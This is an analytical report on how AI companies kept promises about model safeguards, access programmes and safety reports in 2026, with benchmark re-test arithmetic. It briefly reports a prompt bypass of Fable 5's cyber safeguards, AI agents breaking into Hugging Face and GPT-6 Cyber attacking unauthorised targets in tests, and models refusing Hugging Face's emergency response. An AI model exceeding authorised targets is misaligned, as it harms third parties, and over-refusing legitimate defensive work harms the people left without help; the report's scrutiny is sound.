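Anthropic retrained the biology classifier 59 days after launching Fable 5, which had been available for about 40 of those days. The company said users would see far fewer fallbacks when they asked about symptoms, lab results or biology coursework, and health professionals would get more help with clinical tasks. Requests that Anthropic considers dual-use, including virology, toxicology and molecular design, still triggered a fallback. Anthropic said Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

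By then, the fallback model for flagged biology requests had also changed from Claude Opus 4.8 to Claude Opus 5. Biologists whose requests the classifier still flagged therefore got better answers than in June, for reasons unrelated to the classifier's accuracy.

Anthropic's headline figure was a reduction of about 85% in biology-related fallbacks, measured in its own testing and across its own products. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) described this as a cut in biology blocks meant to curb false positives. The figure counts both intended and mistaken blocks, so it doesn't measure the reduction in false positives alone.

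An 85% reduction in biology fallbacks doesn't show whether the new classifier still catches the research Anthropic wants to block. As a made-up example, suppose the launch classifier caused 100 fallbacks, 90 on questions Anthropic wanted to allow and 10 on research it wanted to block. An 85% reduction leaves 15. If the new classifier still catches all 10 research requests, five mistaken blocks remain, and false positives have fallen by 94%. If it catches only two, 13 mistaken blocks remain and false positives have fallen by 86%, but eight requests that Anthropic wanted to block now reach the full model.

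Readers could distinguish these cases only with the miss rates for both versions, and the main text of the post includes neither. The post also doesn't update the launch figure of less than 5% of sessions, so readers can't tell how often an average user still encountered a fallback in August.

The 85% figure is also probably less impressive than it looks, because Anthropic had deliberately blocked almost all biology queries at launch, as it explained in August. A classifier that blocks nearly everything makes many mistakes that are easy to correct, such as stopping a student from asking how cells divide. Separating vaccine research from weapons research is much harder, because both can involve growing the same pathogen. So the speed of the first 85% is a poor guide to how soon professional biologists will be able to use the model.

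### Fable 5.1 and the 60% figure

On 1 September Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.1, and Mythos 5 with Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights and fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) presents the release partly as a response to customers' complaints about price, data retention and safeguards. The company estimated that typical workloads would cost 25% less.

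Safeguards improved mainly in cybersecurity, since Fable 5.1 kept Fable 5's biological safeguards. Anthropic said its changes reduced false positives by 60%, according to ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’*. This figure also comes from Anthropic, but it counts false positives, unlike the August figure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 again defines false positives by what the company intends to block.

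That definition is a problem here because Anthropic changed what it intended to block. By September, it let users at every level of access look for vulnerabilities in source code with Fable 5.1. In June, the government had imposed export controls because a prompt got Fable 5 to do something similar, and in July Anthropic had deployed a classifier to stop it. Anthropic does not connect the new permission with the 60% in the summary of the system card, but it probably accounts for part of the reduction.

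How much of the reduction comes from allowing requests to find vulnerabilities depends on how Anthropic counted false positives. Suppose Fable 5 wrongly blocked 100 requests and deliberately blocked another 50 that asked it to find vulnerabilities, while Fable 5.1 wrongly blocks 60 and allows the other 50. Under the old definition, which excludes the deliberate blocks, false positives fell from 100 to 60, or 40%. Under the new definition, which counts those blocks as errors, they fell from 150 to 60, or 60%. Users meet 60 blocks instead of 150 either way, but only the first comparison measures how much better the classifier has become at applying the same rule.

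The size of the improvement also depends on the baseline, because the July classifier flagged more harmless requests than the June one. If false positives had doubled from 100 to 200, for example, a 60% cut from the July level would leave 80, only 20% fewer than in June. Anthropic says in the system card that Fable 5.1 produces fewer false positives than Fable 5 did "at launch" in June, but the summary gives no number for that comparison.

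Anthropic reported more in September than it had in August about how well its safeguards stop harmful requests. The system card has separate sections on how well the safeguards cover harmful cybersecurity requests and how well they withstand attack. The company said it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. In Anthropic's standard tests with harmful and harmless requests, Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless ones on sensitive subjects, but it gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did.

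Anthropic also disclosed that Fable 5.1's safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5. The new model was better at cyberattacks, so the company chose a wider safety margin while it worked on the classifiers. Users can benefit less than expected from an improved classifier when the next model is more dangerous and needs a wider margin. Customers may therefore wait a long time for the newest model's safeguards to trigger as rarely as those on older models, even if Anthropic keeps its promise to refine them.

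One benchmark result directly measures the effect of the remaining false positives. paddo noticed that Anthropic had listed Fable and Mythos separately in one benchmark table for the first time. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of coding agents, and Anthropic attributed the gap in a footnote to cybersecurity safeguards triggering on unrelated tasks. The two models have identical weights, so only the safeguards can explain the difference. Unlike a percentage reduction, the gap measures how much of the model's ability programmers lose in ordinary work.

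paddo also found in the system card that every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests had run on the fallback model. This is reassuring about the classifiers, which kept the attackers away from Fable 5.1 itself. It also means that the fallback model needs safeguards of its own, because an attacker can reach it simply by triggering a block.

### Fable 5.2

Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, five months after Fable 5. It cut the price by a fifth and again sold one model with two levels of safeguards. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the system card, confirms that the two differ only in their safeguards.

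Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, gives no figure for false positives. According to the page, many queries about biology and cybersecurity still go to less capable models. In most Claude applications, flagged biology requests go to Opus 5 and flagged cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8, which also answered them in June. By November Anthropic was recommending Opus 5.5 for everyday work, so a security researcher whose request was wrongly flagged got an answer from a model well behind the company's current ones.

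The benchmark table for Fable 5.2 is more useful to customers than the one for Fable 5, in which Anthropic gave the higher of the Fable and Mythos scores. The scores for Fable 5.2 come from tests with the safeguards on, and the table labels the results where only Mythos 5.2 was tested. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. This 0.7-point gap is much smaller than the 5.1-point gap in September, but the tests are different, so the comparison doesn't show that the safeguards had become less intrusive.

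### The June promises and their outcomes

The table lists what Anthropic promised on 9 June, with days counted from that date. "At most" means the change had happened by the day shown, possibly earlier.

| Promise | June wording | What happened | Days | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer false positives | "as quickly as we can" | More in coding from 1 July; about 85% fewer biology fallbacks on 7 August; 60% fewer cybersecurity false positives on 1 September | 59 and 84 | Kept, by Anthropic's own figures |
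| Biology access for some researchers | "in the coming weeks" | Life Sciences Verification Program running by 1 September | At most 84 | Probably late |
| Wider access to Mythos 5 | "soon" | Suspended on 12 June; back for some US organisations from 26 June; security organisations could apply for newer Mythos models by 9 November | At most 153 | Late |
| Fable 5 on subscription plans through 22 June | "at no extra cost" | Suspended on 12 June; limited access from 1 to 7 July | 3 | Partly kept |
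| Return to the plans as a standard feature | "as quickly as we can" | Fable 5.2 available to subscribers in November, on unclear terms | Unknown | Unknown |
| Keeping customer data for 30 days | "all traffic" | Became a default with exceptions | At most 165 | Partly reversed |
| Deleting the data after 30 days | "in almost all cases" | Outsiders cannot check | Unknown | Unknown |
| Publishing the genomics results | "in the coming months" | No confirmed publication | Unknown | Unknown |

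In the first verdict, Anthropic gets credit for the result, regardless of speed. The verdict also covers two subjects. The June safeguards included chemistry too, but the August figure covers only biology.

The biology programme is harder to judge because its opening date is uncertain. On 7 August, more than eight weeks after launch, Anthropic still described professional access as a gap it was committed to closing. On 1 September it described the Life Sciences Verification Program as an existing route to Mythos 5.1, so the programme had opened within 12 weeks of launch. A few researchers may have joined earlier by invitation, which would satisfy the word "some". But most readers would have taken "in the coming weeks" to mean before August.

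Participants may also get less than Anthropic first described. In June the company planned to give a small number of researchers Fable 5 with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed. It now says the programme provides Claude models with "a refined set of safeguards more permissive for biology-related work". Some safeguards evidently remain, so a vetted scientist could still have a request blocked. But the programme covers Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, and life science professionals can apply for it.

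Everyone lost access to Mythos 5 on 12 June, and on 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government to restore it to the wider group of American and foreign partners in Project Glasswing. In September, Mythos 5.1 was open only to US companies and individuals, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5.1 With Lower Costs and Fewer False Positives* (2026). Security teams could not yet get it through the Cyber Verification Program, which Anthropic said would offer it "in the near future". Enterprise customers could benefit from it indirectly through Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities and suggests fixes.

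By November, organisations working in security or biomedicine could apply for Mythos 5.2 through programmes that Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) calls "recently expanded". This is the systematic application process that Anthropic had said in June would come "soon". Anthropic had not given a date, but five months is a long wait for something announced as coming soon, even allowing for the suspension. By then, the product page listed Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, but not Mythos 5, among the models that security teams could apply for.

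Anthropic lists Fable 5.2 as available to Pro, Max, Ultra, Team and Enterprise users, but does not specify on the product page how much use each plan includes or whether subscribers need credits. These details determine whether Anthropic kept its June promise to make Fable a standard part of the plans again, because subscribers could already buy credits in July. Digital Matters' *Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) mentions launch offers that varied by plan, so at least some of the November terms may have been temporary.

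Anthropic kept customer data for 30 days to detect attacks that unfold over many requests and to find and reduce false positives. Businesses with strict privacy rules objected to such policies, and in September the company announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that stores the data on infrastructure the customer controls and runs automated monitoring there. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.2 without any data retention. This exception protects their privacy but leaves Anthropic with less data for detecting attacks and correcting its classifiers.

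Outsiders have little evidence for judging whether Anthropic keeps its deletion promise. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* notes that Anthropic published a white paper explaining when it keeps data for longer than 30 days. Customers can read these exceptions but can't check how often Anthropic uses them. Forrester also points out that a White House order on sharing new models with the government came with a 30-day period, and suggests that safety monitoring and government visibility are now closely related. The matching periods are weak evidence of a connection, because the order is about access to models before release and the retention rule is about customers' data.

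Anthropic promised to publish its full genomics results "in the coming months". According to the launch post, Mythos 5 worked largely on its own for more than a week, gathered data on millions of cells from 138 animal species, and trained a model to recognise cells that do the same job in distantly related animals. Anthropic reported that this model outperformed one recently published in the journal *Science*, despite being 100 times smaller. Anthropic gave no exact deadline, so the promise is not clearly late, but until it publishes the results, other biologists cannot check which tests the new model did better on or whether the comparison was fair.

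### The argument over releasing early

In August Anthropic defended its decision to launch with broad safeguards, writing that users would have received Fable 5 weeks or months later if the company had waited until the biology safeguards were much more precise. The timeline supports this, since the improved biology classifier arrived 59 days after launch. Waiting for it would have kept programmers, lawyers and financial analysts from using the model all that time, although most of their work had nothing to do with biology.

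This defence is strongest for the users whom the safeguards blocked. A biologist whose question triggered a fallback in June got an answer from Opus 4.8, the same model the biologist would have been using if Anthropic had delayed the launch. By this reasoning, early release helped many users and left the biologist no worse off. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Goldman that Fable 5 scored 10 to 20 points higher than Opus 4.8 and other leading models, which gives an idea of what other users gained from the early release.

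Anthropic also argued that a false positive gives a user a somewhat slower and worse result, whereas a single failure in biology could be catastrophic. The company judged that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor substantial help, and it cited a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological or chemical weapons programmes. Anyone who accepts that judgement should be willing to tolerate many false positives at first, while the developer learns what it can safely allow.

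But the comparison with a delay doesn't account for every drawback. From July, programmers ran into more false positives in the middle of tasks that Fable 5 could do in June, and an unexpected switch to a weaker model can be worse than choosing that model at the start. Anthropic also had commercial reasons to launch quickly. Goldman notes that the company had confidentially filed for a stock market listing just over a week earlier. This is a reason to be careful about accepting Anthropic's estimate of how long a delay would have lasted, though it doesn't refute the company's argument.

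Anthropic itself thinks AI's greatest opportunity to benefit the world is in biology and medicine, so critics of the broad blocking can argue that the safeguards withheld the model from the people who could have done the most good with it. Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that someone using AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease would now get refusals or worse help. Neyshabur thought concentrating these abilities in a few hands slows scientific progress and harms humanity on balance. Even Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before and praised the model, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

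The September decision to allow vulnerability discovery gives these critics some support. Anthropic had already found in June that weaker models could do what the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do, so blocking it did very little to protect the public. The company could reasonably reply that it needed time to test which kinds of vulnerability work were safe to allow, and that competing models had improved by September. But the July classifier still made routine programming harder in order to block something attackers could get elsewhere.

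Others thought Anthropic had been too permissive. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that the company had gone from saying no existing safeguards were good enough for this class of model to selling one publicly in less than three months. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All, Anthropic Announces* reported that cybersecurity experts had warned the guardrails might not be sufficient. The Amazon bypass appeared within days, which seemed to support their warning. But by 30 June nobody had reported a universal jailbreak, and the US government's AI testing centre had examined the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong. So far, the evidence that Fable 5 blocked too much is stronger than the evidence that it blocked too little, though successful misuse would also be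 harder to notice than a mistaken refusal.

The hidden safeguard is a separate dispute because it concerned honesty as well as caution. Secrecy can be defended on practical grounds, since people trying to evade a visible block can see which wording failed and keep rephrasing until something works. A notice would also not deter the customers Anthropic worried about most, those who would knowingly break its terms.

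A user who receives a deliberately poor answer cannot tell it from an ordinary mistake. An AI researcher might abandon a good method because Fable 5 wrote bad code for it, and outside testers could record a weakness that the model doesn't have. Even users whom the safeguard never affected have reason to be suspicious, because they cannot rule it out. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the covert loss of access "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, thought the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as a cover for monopoly.

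Making the fallback visible answered the objection about secrecy, but not the one from Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI. He pointed out that Anthropic lets itself use its best model for frontier AI research while hindering others who try. If the danger lies in speeding up AI development, Anthropic's own use adds to it. Anthropic, which is not a neutral judge, would have to argue that its safeguards are better than its competitors'.

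On the main question, Anthropic has the better argument about general users, who had Fable 5 for about 40 days before the improved biology classifier was ready. Its argument is weaker about professional biologists, who had no established route to the model's full abilities for perhaps as long as 12 weeks. They only needed a way for Anthropic to vet them and lift the safeguards, as it had done for its cybersecurity partners on launch day, and that didn't require a more precise classifier.

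## What followed the promises of OpenAI, Google and xAI

There is less evidence about other developers than about Anthropic and Fable 5, but enough to check parts of the pattern. OpenAI gave some vetted defenders wider use of GPT-6 Astra within nine weeks of launch, then put tighter cybersecurity limits on its next general model. Google published one safety report weeks late and gave two different answers about another. xAI missed at least two dates for its next major model, Grok 5.

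### Astra and the Daybreak programme

At launch on 3 September 2026, Astra could review code for security problems and help fix them. It refused more advanced work, such as writing a proof-of-concept exploit, which is code that shows an attacker could use a flaw. In its launch post, OpenAI said it planned to "roll out less restrictive safeguards in the coming weeks" through Daybreak, its programme for vetted security professionals. Those professionals would be able to confirm flaws with working exploits, analyse malware and build tools that detect attacks.

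This promise specifies a group, a set of tasks and a rough date, so it is easier to check than OpenAI's plan to "keep calibrating" the safeguards. The promise also depended on a condition that only OpenAI could judge, because the company would widen access once it was confident that Astra had "the right calibration" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*).

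A small group of testers could use the advanced abilities from the start. Forlini reports that the group included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name them. Ordinary customers were still waiting for the model itself. The day after launch, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had apologised for the staggered release and promised broader access soon.

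The next step was to come through Daybreak Blue, one of two tiers OpenAI had introduced in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Blue is for defensive work, and the other tier, Red, is for work that imitates an attacker, such as breaking into a client's systems with permission to find weak points.

By 5 November, nine weeks after launch, some Blue customers had Astra, so OpenAI kept its promise to some defenders. On that day OpenAI extended this early access to more organisations and, for the first time, to individual security researchers, according to Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*. The exact date on which the first Blue customers got the model is uncertain, but "weeks" is a fair description if access opened in September or early October.

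| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI opened | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| April | GPT-5.4-Cyber | Vetted applicants |
| 10 August | GPT-5.6-Cyber | Some Daybreak Red customers |
| 3 September | Astra with advanced cybersecurity abilities | Unnamed testers |
| By 5 November | Astra through Daybreak Blue | Some approved defenders |
| 5 November | The same access, extended | More organisations and individual researchers |
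| 5 November | GPT-6 Cyber | Selected Daybreak Red customers |
| 5 November | GPT-5.6-Cyber, extended | All Daybreak Red customers |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra, with tighter cybersecurity limits | General customers |

The access tier matters at least as much as the date. With the previous general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, Blue access switched off the separate guardrails around the model, but the model could still refuse requests. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* reports that Sol completed only 2% of advanced cybersecurity requests with Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95%. A vetted defender using Sol could therefore receive "less restrictive" safeguards and still get almost no help with the most advanced requests.

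Blue access to Astra probably allows more than that, because Astra did very well on the exploit tests OpenAI ran with Blue access. But OpenAI also built more of Astra's protection into the model's own refusals, which remain when a classifier is switched off.

### A specialist model instead of a looser default

GPT-6 Cyber is a version of Astra that OpenAI trained for authorised vulnerability research. OpenAI says the model beats Astra on most cybersecurity tasks, and in an early campaign on the Firefox browser it found 81 previously unknown flaws that Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated as high severity. Irregular, an outside AI security laboratory, found the two models broadly comparable except on long, multi-step tasks, where GPT-6 Cyber was stronger. Much of the benefit to defenders may therefore come from fewer refusals rather than greater ability.

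In response to the break-in at Hugging Face in July, OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Cyber to attack only the targets that a researcher has authorised. To test this, OpenAI gave the model a difficult assignment in an environment with other services that were deliberately easy to break into. Without extra safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber attacked one of those services in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI observed no such attacks when it added the instructions.

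According to Riley, OpenAI said GPT-6 Cyber would reach all Red customers over the coming weeks. That promise was only a month old in early December, so it is too early to call the rollout late. OpenAI launched the previous model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, on 10 August and began opening it to every Red customer on 5 November, 87 days later. At the same pace, the last Red customers would get GPT-6 Cyber at the end of January 2027.

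OpenAI's earlier programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, also gave vetted people a more permissive model than the public got. Daybreak seems to have absorbed it, since the Daybreak sign-up link in OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* still leads to a form with the old name. OpenAI has kept replacing the specialist model, releasing GPT-5.4-Cyber in April and announcing a full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber in June, in *Daybreak* (2026). According to eSecurity Planet, GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3% of advanced requests, so its successor's 95% was a large improvement for anyone with access.

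Even with vetted access available, many defenders were still meeting high refusal rates across the leading companies' models in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI then tried to reach more defenders through subsidies. On the day it launched Astra, it committed $1 billion to subsidised Daybreak access, training and support for people who protect essential services (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, 2026). A week later it announced an agreement that gives US federal, state, local and tribal governments free licences and half-price usage (*Expanding AI access and cyber defense*, 2026). Subsidies help a water company or a city that could not otherwise afford the tools, but they don't change what the model refuses.

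Anthropic has moved in the same direction, rebuilding its Cyber Verification Program around three tiers of access in October, as Riley notes. Both companies now sort security customers into groups with different permissions. This lets them loosen safeguards for a few hundred organisations without having to make the default classifier much more accurate, but it leaves out anyone who lacks the credentials or the time to apply.

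### Tighter limits in GPT-6.2

OpenAI tightened its limits on high-risk cybersecurity help for general customers when it launched GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November, 75 days after the first Astra. It acknowledged that the limits might restrict some legitimate vulnerability research and security testing, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026).

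This doesn't strictly break a promise. OpenAI had promised looser safeguards only to Daybreak customers, and its plan to reduce unnecessary interruptions applied to the monitoring system that pauses tasks. The company could make the model refuse more requests and still interrupt fewer harmless tasks. But a security researcher outside Daybreak who read in September that the safeguards would cause "more friction than we ultimately intend" could reasonably have expected less friction by November, not more.

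Anthropic also tightened Fable 5's safeguards in July, then relaxed the rules on finding vulnerabilities for all users in September. OpenAI had taken no comparable step for general users by the time it launched GPT-6.2. The comparison is rough, because the two companies started from different rules and how often a model refuses can rise or fall from one release to the next.

None of OpenAI's launch posts for Astra gives a rate of mistaken refusals or interruptions, and neither Riley nor EconoTimes reports one for the November models. Such a figure is most likely to be in the safeguards section of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on launch day. In its announcements, OpenAI reported to a hundredth of a percentage point how often GPT-6 Cyber goes beyond its authorised targets, but a customer deciding whether to build a product on Astra also needs to know how often it will stop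 during legitimate work.

Hugging Face has experienced both kinds of error. After OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, it tried to use Anthropic's models to respond to the attack, but they refused. Forlini reports that the company said this forced it to turn to an open Chinese model. A safeguard that mistakes an emergency response for an attack can leave the victim without help when it is most needed and there is no time to apply for trusted access.

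### When Google published its safety reports

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it described as its most capable model so far, in late March 2025 without publishing a model card, a safety report that other companies call a system card. On 2 April a Google DeepMind spokesperson said the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The report still had not appeared a week later (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). Google published a model card in mid-April, about three weeks after the launch.

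Critics saw the gap as a broken promise, because Google had made related commitments three times. In July 2023, it agreed at the White House to publish reports on all major public releases more powerful than the best existing models. It later accepted a G7 code of conduct with a similar requirement. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, it promised to disclose its models' capabilities and limitations and to be open about its risk assessments.

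As Nolan and Kahn describe it, the White House pledge covers what the reports should contain but sets no deadline. Google could therefore argue that a report three weeks after launch satisfies it. But such a delay defeats much of the report's purpose, because businesses and outside researchers need it most when they are deciding whether to use a model, and many had already decided by mid-April.

Google's explanation also makes the delay harder to excuse. If the company had finished its tests before release, as its spokesperson said, it only had to write up the results and decide what was safe to disclose. That can take time, particularly when a result might help an attacker, but Google chose the release date and could have allowed time for this work. It also did not answer questions about whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model, although it had given the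 British institute earlier versions of Gemini.

Like Google, OpenAI published late. It released the system card for Deep Research, a tool that carries out long searches and writes up the findings, weeks after the tool itself. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group, told Nolan and Kahn that such companies were "clearly releasing models too quickly".

Later reports seem to have come out more promptly. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026 with a model card, and the main 2026 launches from Anthropic and OpenAI also came with system cards on the same day. Publishing on time lets customers read a document before they start relying on the model, but it doesn't mean the document is thorough.

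### The Deep Think dispute

On 12 February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 3 spends longer reasoning about hard problems. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's Frontier Safety Framework, its policy for handling severe risks, commits the company to new evaluations whenever an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The question was whether Google had run and published any for this update.

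The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' safety policies, asked Google about this. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, the spokesperson said that Google had also run further safety tests and that these had shown the model to be safe to release.

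The benchmark scores do not settle whether the update was a material improvement. They compare a slow reasoning mode with an ordinary model, so some of the gap comes from the extra time rather than the February update. The previous version of Deep Think would be a fairer baseline. Skill at visual puzzles also isn't dangerous in itself. But Google's wording refers to performance in general and makes no exception for gains from longer reasoning. Most readers would call a score 2.7 times as high a material increase, and evaluations are meant to find out whether dangerous abilities have improved as well.

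The two answers can both be true, since Google might have thought the old evaluations were sufficient and still run extra ones to be safe. The commitment Gallagher quotes is to conduct evaluations, not to publish them, so if the second answer is accurate, Google kept its promise. Outsiders have only the spokesperson's word for this, because the answer includes neither the risks Google tested nor the results.

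A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher takes this as a sign that the new Deep Think had been running on 3.1 Pro. If so, the first answer was wrong, and the public had used a new model for seven days while Google referred them to the evaluation of an old one. The timing makes this plausible but does not prove it, because Google could have finished two separate projects in the same month.

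If Deep Think did run on 3.1 Pro, the risk was probably small. Google later placed 3.1 Pro below its own critical level for biological and chemical risks, although extra reasoning time could make Deep Think somewhat more capable than 3.1 Pro. The accuracy of Google's answer matters more than the seven days, because customers and regulators depend on such answers whenever a developer says that an old evaluation covers a new product. They usually can't check which model the product uses.

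### Grok 5

Elon Musk, who heads xAI, said in August 2025 that the company would release Grok 5 before the end of that year. In November 2025 he moved the date to the first quarter of 2026. xAI instead kept releasing versions of Grok 4, including Grok 4.1 Thinking and Grok 4.20. On 10 November 2026, more than seven months after that quarter ended, Musk was still describing Grok 5 as a future model.

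According to International Business Times UK, Musk also said that day that the next version, Grok 4.8, was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and predicted that Grok 5 would pass Opus 5.5 within two or three months. That deadline, between 10 January and 10 February 2027, has not yet passed.

The forecast is clearer than most because it names a competitor and a period, and Opus 5.5 will not improve while xAI catches up. But it doesn't specify a test. Companies regularly lead on some benchmarks and trail on others, so xAI could probably find at least one on which Grok 5 wins. Catching up with Opus 5.5 also wouldn't necessarily mean catching up with Anthropic, which already sells a stronger model, Fable 5.2.

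xAI was late with a safety document as well. Like other companies at the Seoul summit, it promised to publish a framework for handling severe risks. In February 2025 it released a draft that consisted largely of placeholders, and a more complete version followed in August, six months after the deadline. Gallagher writes that the August version barred xAI from deploying any model that lies more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that losing control of a model is arguably a greater danger when it acts as an agent, as coding models often do. Either way, a reader of the framework in August would not have expected the exception.

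### How the delays compare

The table lists these cases alongside the main promises about Fable 5. Each wait is counted from the launch or the promise, except where the developer had set a date.

| Kind of promise | Case | Wait or delay |
|---|---|---|
| New capability | Astra, promised "soon" on 1 September | 2 days until the first customers had it |
| New capability | Grok 5, first due by the end of 2025 | Over 10 months late on 10 November 2026 |
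| Looser safeguards | Astra for vetted defenders | At most 63 days |
| Looser safeguards | GPT-6 Cyber for all Daybreak Red customers | Still open after a month |
| Looser safeguards | Fable 5, fewer false positives | 59 days in biology, 84 in cybersecurity |
| Looser safeguards | Fable 5, biology access for some researchers | At most 84 days |
| Looser safeguards | Mythos 5, wider access | At most 153 days |
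| Safety document | Gemini 2.5 Pro model card | About 3 weeks after launch |
| Safety document | Deep Research system card | Weeks after launch |
| Safety document | xAI's risk framework | 6 months late |

The two-day wait for Astra makes OpenAI look better than it should, because the company had announced a delay in early August and promised "soon" only when the release was almost ready. Musk, by contrast, began giving dates for Grok 5 more than a year before there was a model to release. The difference in waits probably reflects when each company made its promises more than how quickly it worked.

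Waits for looser safeguards are more consistent. Where developers have loosened them, vetted or ordinary users got some of the change within about two to five months, and the first to benefit were usually organisations the developer already knew. Anthropic and OpenAI both released more capable models during the same period, so customers waiting for one model's safeguards to loosen often ended up using its successor, which had new restrictions.

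Ten promises from four companies are far too few to show that companies are generally slower to keep one kind than another, and they are not a random sample. The Fable 5 and Astra cases come from two prominent, well-documented launches. Reporters and a watchdog group drew attention to the safety documents because they were late, while the many system cards published on time got no such coverage. Grok 5 is in the table because Musk discusses release dates in public and most other chief executives are more careful. A fair estimate of how often companies are late would need a list of promises made before anyone knew the outcomes.

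The delays differ more clearly in their consequences than in their lengths. When a new model is late, customers keep using the old one. When looser safeguards are late, legitimate users are worse off, but the public may be somewhat safer in the meantime. A late safety document has no such benefit, because people are already using the model without information that could have helped them decide whether to use it.

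## What independent tests found after release

Most figures on how models changed after launch come from the companies that sell them, but outsiders can check for changes in behaviour by repeating the same test on a deployed model at a later date. Such a re-test measures the whole service a customer receives, including any classifiers and fallback models, so a lower score doesn't show which part is responsible.

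### The BridgeBench re-test of Fable 5

BridgeMind tested Claude Fable 5 on its coding benchmark, BridgeBench, in June 2026 and again after Anthropic restored the model on 1 July. It reported that the model's score fell from 86.2 to 25.9 on debugging and from 73.6 to 38.4 on refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). It also reported a fall from 75.9 to 61.7 on a test of hallucination (making things up), where higher is better.

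These numbers seemed to confirm the suspicion that Anthropic had brought back a weaker model. The reply was that the model was unchanged and that BridgeMind's tasks had happened to trigger the stricter July classifier, so Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead of Fable 5.

Simple arithmetic can test that explanation. Suppose that a share f of the debugging tasks fell back, that the replacement answers scored x on average, and that Fable 5 did as well as before on the rest. If all the tasks are equally hard, then:

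25.9 = (1 − f) × 86.2 + f × x

If every replacement answer scored zero, about 70% of tasks fell back. If the replacement answers scored higher, more tasks must have fallen back to produce the same result. If they averaged 25.9, every task must have fallen back, and if they averaged more than 25.9, no share of tasks falling back could produce that result.

Opus 4.8 would very probably have scored above 25.9. The older Opus 4.6 scored 60.1 on BridgeBench's coding tasks in early 2026, according to Aigazine. That is only a rough guide, because the score covers several kinds of task and BridgeMind may have changed the suite since. But if Opus 4.8 did about as well on debugging as Opus 4.6 did overall, Fable 5's score would have stayed near 60 even if Opus 4.8 had answered every question.

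The explanation still fails if the tasks were not equally difficult. If the classifier sent the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8, as paddo recounts, Fable 5 presumably scored below its average on those tasks in June. Each fallback would then lower the score by less, so the share of tasks falling back would have to be even higher than 70%. Under the assumption most favourable to the explanation, that Fable 5 had scored 100 on every task that was later flagged, at least 60% of the tasks must still have been affected, and the replacement answers could have averaged no more than about 30.

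More likely, BridgeMind's test counted most flagged requests as failures. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes how this could happen. In Anthropic's own apps, flagged requests went to Opus 4.8 automatically. Through the API, which most evaluators used, the same flag produced a refusal. The evaluator could then turn on a fallback or score the task as a failure.

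In June, Vals AI, a company that tests models on practical work, measured how this choice affected Fable 5's scores. With the fallback on, the model scored 93.18% on the GPQA Diamond science questions and came second. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, it scored 55.56% and came 94th. Its overall score on the Vals Index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, because the refusals were concentrated in a few subjects.

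The same kind of collapse could have happened on BridgeBench. Aigazine reports that the suite had 130 tasks in early 2026 and lists six categories. If BridgeMind divided the tasks evenly among the categories, about 22 were debugging tasks, and 15 or so refusals would account for the whole drop. BridgeMind could settle the question by counting the refusals in its logs.

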